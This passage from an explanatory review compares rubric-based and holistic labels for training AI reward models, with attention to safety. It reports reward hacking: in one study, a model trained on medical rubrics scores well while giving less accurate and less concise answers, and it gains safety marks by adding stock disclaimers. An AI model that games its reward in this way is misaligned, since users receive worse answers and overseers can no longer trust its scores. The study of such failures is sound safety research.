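The head start was starting from an existing reward model instead of an ordinary language model. The rule-based models had it too, so the fair comparison is 85.5% for equally weighted rules against 82.7% for preferences. All of that gain came from safe requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. On the other four tests, equally weighted rules did no better than preferences. ENCORE's weights brought a further gain on questions an assistant should not answer.

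*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with an overall safety verdict for training AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for each training task, consisting mostly of facts a program could check, such as whether the agent had used a tool it should have avoided. One version of the agent learned from these rubrics, and another learned from a guard model's single verdict of safe or unsafe. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the average risk score across four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9% with rubrics and to 26.0% with the guard model. The gap was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 24.8% with rubrics and 27.7% with the guard model.

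The same experiment offers weak evidence that preference labels discard useful information. Loye and colleagues used the same rubrics to pick the best and worst of 12 answers to each task, then trained the smaller model on those pairs with DPO. Its risk score fell only to 37.6%. The training algorithm also differed, which may explain much of the gap, and the experiment used no human preferences.

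### High marks for worse answers

Training a model on a list of criteria rewards any answer that meets them, even one that is worse in ways the list doesn't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical questions, each with its own rubric. Three leading language models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they weren't.

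On a seven-point scale, the graders without rubrics rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include. A model can also earn marks for safety by adding a stock disclaimer.

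This strongly supports keeping an overall judgement, since the same graders noticed a decline when they put the rubric aside. It is less certain that human raters would have noticed it, because clinicians on the MOOVE platform tended to choose longer and more complete answers, which the trained model supplied, and Hosking's crowdworkers often missed errors in confident prose. The study that found the decline also measured general quality rather than harm.

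When a rubric adds up criteria, an answer can also make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. Suppose a rubric for advice on painkillers has ten items of equal weight, one of them a warning about bleeding. An answer that omits the warning but meets the other nine scores 0.9, while one that gives the warning but misses two lesser items scores 0.8, so training favours the dangerous answer. One remedy is to group criteria that must all hold. Loye and colleagues did something similar by penalising a whole dimension of the rubric, such as the safety of tool use, if the agent broke any strict criterion in it.

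Criteria can also reward the wrong thing. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a rubric written by a language model gave a confident false claim 64 more points than an admission that the evidence did not settle the question. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores answers against a random part of the rubric at each step. The changing criteria make the rubric harder for the assistant to exploit, but they can't add harms that the full rubric omits.

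### Asking about harm separately

If a rater notices a danger in an answer but prefers that answer anyway, a single vote doesn't record the danger. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected separate votes for *PKU-SafeRLHF* on which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. In their example, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. The answer that starts to explain wins on helpfulness, and the one that declines wins on harmlessness. The dataset also includes single votes that weigh both qualities.

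If raters vote separately on helpfulness and safety, a developer can train a reward model on each set of votes and prevent a high helpfulness score from offsetting a safety problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes one such method, Safe RLHF, which treats safety as a constraint on training instead of adding it to the helpfulness score.

The best evidence for asking about harm separately is that Anthropic's reward model improved after it was trained on comparisons about harm. But a separate question can't help a rater who looks for harm and sees nothing wrong, and it means each pair needs two judgements. Ji and colleagues, who used more than 28 annotators with help from language models, found that finer categories of harm overlapped more and that annotators sorted the same answers differently.

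### Criteria first, verdict afterwards

A rater can also work through the criteria and then give an overall score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested this approach with LLM graders on pairs of medical answers. Graders of every size picked the preferred answer more often when they read the criteria before giving one overall score, and the smallest graders improved the most.

A list might help human raters in the same way, by reminding them what matters. It might also narrow their attention, because someone who has just ticked ten boxes may feel the job is done. The experiment measured agreement with answers already marked as better, so it doesn't show whether the graders would have noticed an unlisted harm. A separate box for unease, like the one the doctors in Flanders filled in, would let raters flag such harms and take little extra effort, although going through the criteria first slows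 every judgement.

A free-text field for other harms lets raters describe what worries them. Someone has to read and sort the replies, but the developer can learn from them which rule is missing, which a vote can't show. NVIDIA's "Other" option, for example, led to candidate categories such as manipulation. The form should also let raters flag a worry they can't explain, as NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" label did.

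### What to do with one worried rater

Most of the 19 unlisted harms in Sparrow's conversations were found because one person flagged them. Acting on a single flag keeps warnings that a majority vote would discard, but requires more reviewing.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain an unlisted harm, and five raters read each answer. As in the earlier invented example, each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a harm and a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless answer. Checking every answer with at least one flag would mean reviewing about 2,300 answers to find 83 harmful ones. Requiring at least two flags would reduce the number to review to about 270, of which 47 would be harmful. The better threshold depends on how serious the harm might be and how many reviewers the developer can afford. Reviewers also need the authority to act, which OpenAI addressed after the GPT-4o update by promising to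 let qualitative concerns block a launch.

Specialists are the natural reviewers for answers about medicine, abuse or suicide. Lay raters' flags are a poor way to choose which answers specialists see, because lay people miss so much inaccurate medical advice. A developer could instead choose answers by subject or at random. Mu and colleagues describe something close to random sampling, with weekly audits of a sample of annotators' labels to look for gaps in the instructions. However, specialists cost more than crowdworkers and don't always agree with each other.

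Showing raters a critique written by a language model can help them notice faults before they settle on a label. OpenAI's CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented problems, and a fluent critique may sway raters who would have judged correctly alone. Recording each rater's verdict before showing the critique would limit that risk and show how often the critique changed someone's mind, but it would require a second reading.

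### Turning a find into a rule

An overall judgement is more useful in the long run if someone works out the reason for it and adds that reason to the rubric. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. At each step of training, they sampled answers to the same request from the current assistant and from an earlier version. A language model compared the answers in pairs, listed differences that the rubric did not cover, and turned those into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the system typically had about eight new criteria, which it immediately used to score the answers. It used the comparisons to produce new criteria, not as the reward.

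The researchers tested the resulting assistants on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark in which a language model compares answers to general requests.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from an LLM grader | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
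| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The criteria drawn from pairs had the highest win rate before adjusting for length, which suggests that comparing two answers is a good way to find what a list has left out. After the adjustment, though, they added only 2.4 points to the human-written rubrics and barely beat the fixed general list, so much of the gain may come from longer answers.

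Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, then

‖ideal update − actual update‖ ≤ C × Σ|w_unlisted|

An update is the change that a training step makes to the assistant's parameters, and C depends on how sensitive the assistant's answers are to those parameters. The limit on how far training can go wrong rises with the weight of the missing criteria, so adding a rule against a grave harm lowers it more than adding several rules about style.

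*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a 2025 proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward that the set fails to capture. This is a reason to keep looking for missed harms after adding each new rule, though the proof doesn't show that the uncaptured part is large or dangerous in practice.

Rezaei's experiments provide little direct evidence about harm, because the general requests were chosen to be safe and the others were science and mathematics problems. The instructions also told the language model to base every new criterion on one of the two answers rather than its own knowledge. If neither version of the assistant warns a survivor that her partner may notice a changed password, comparing their answers will not reveal the omission, and a specialist would have to supply the rule that requires the warning.

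### Rules judged by the votes they should correct

Several methods now learn rules from preference data. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derived a set of general criteria from only 70 preference pairs. *C2* (2026) trained a language model on preferences to write better rubrics, and the share of rubrics containing irrelevant criteria fell from 26% to 13%. People can read and challenge such rules, but the rules may reproduce the raters' oversights. For example, if raters tended to prefer the guide to the colleague's address, the method may produce a criterion such as "answers the question directly".

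ENCORE contains a subtler version of this trap. It gives more weight to rules whose ratings are less spread out, as measured by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

w = e^(−H/2) ÷ the sum of e^(−H/2) over all the rules

Here p is the share of answers that receive a given rating. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has an entropy of zero, and one that divides answers evenly between two ratings has an entropy of 0.69. The first rule therefore gets about 1.4 times the weight of the second.

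The formula doesn't use raters' votes, but Li, Chen and colleagues use those votes to justify it. They call low-entropy rules reliable because ratings based on those rules more often favored the answer that people had preferred. In the PKU-SafeRLHF data, the correlation between entropy and this accuracy was −0.96. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose rules for each pair by a different method but justify it similarly, by how much the rules reveal about people's "true preferences".

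Suppose a new rule forbids helping a user locate a private person, and 60 of 100 raters had chosen the address guide over a refusal. The rule favors the refusal, so it agrees with only 40 of the raters, which is worse than a coin toss. A developer who judged rules by their agreement with votes would discard it, even though it corrects the raters' mistake. ENCORE's formula might well keep the rule, since most answers have nothing to do with finding people and would all get the same rating. But the high correlation is no evidence that the formula gives the right weight to rules that should conflict with the votes.

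To find out whether rule-based labels do better, or whether combining them with holistic labels helps, a developer needs harmful answers that specialists have identified, including some that raters preferred. OpenAI fitted the weights in its rule-based rewards to rankings taken from the policy, so raters' blind spots could not distort the weights, although gaps in the policy could still do so.
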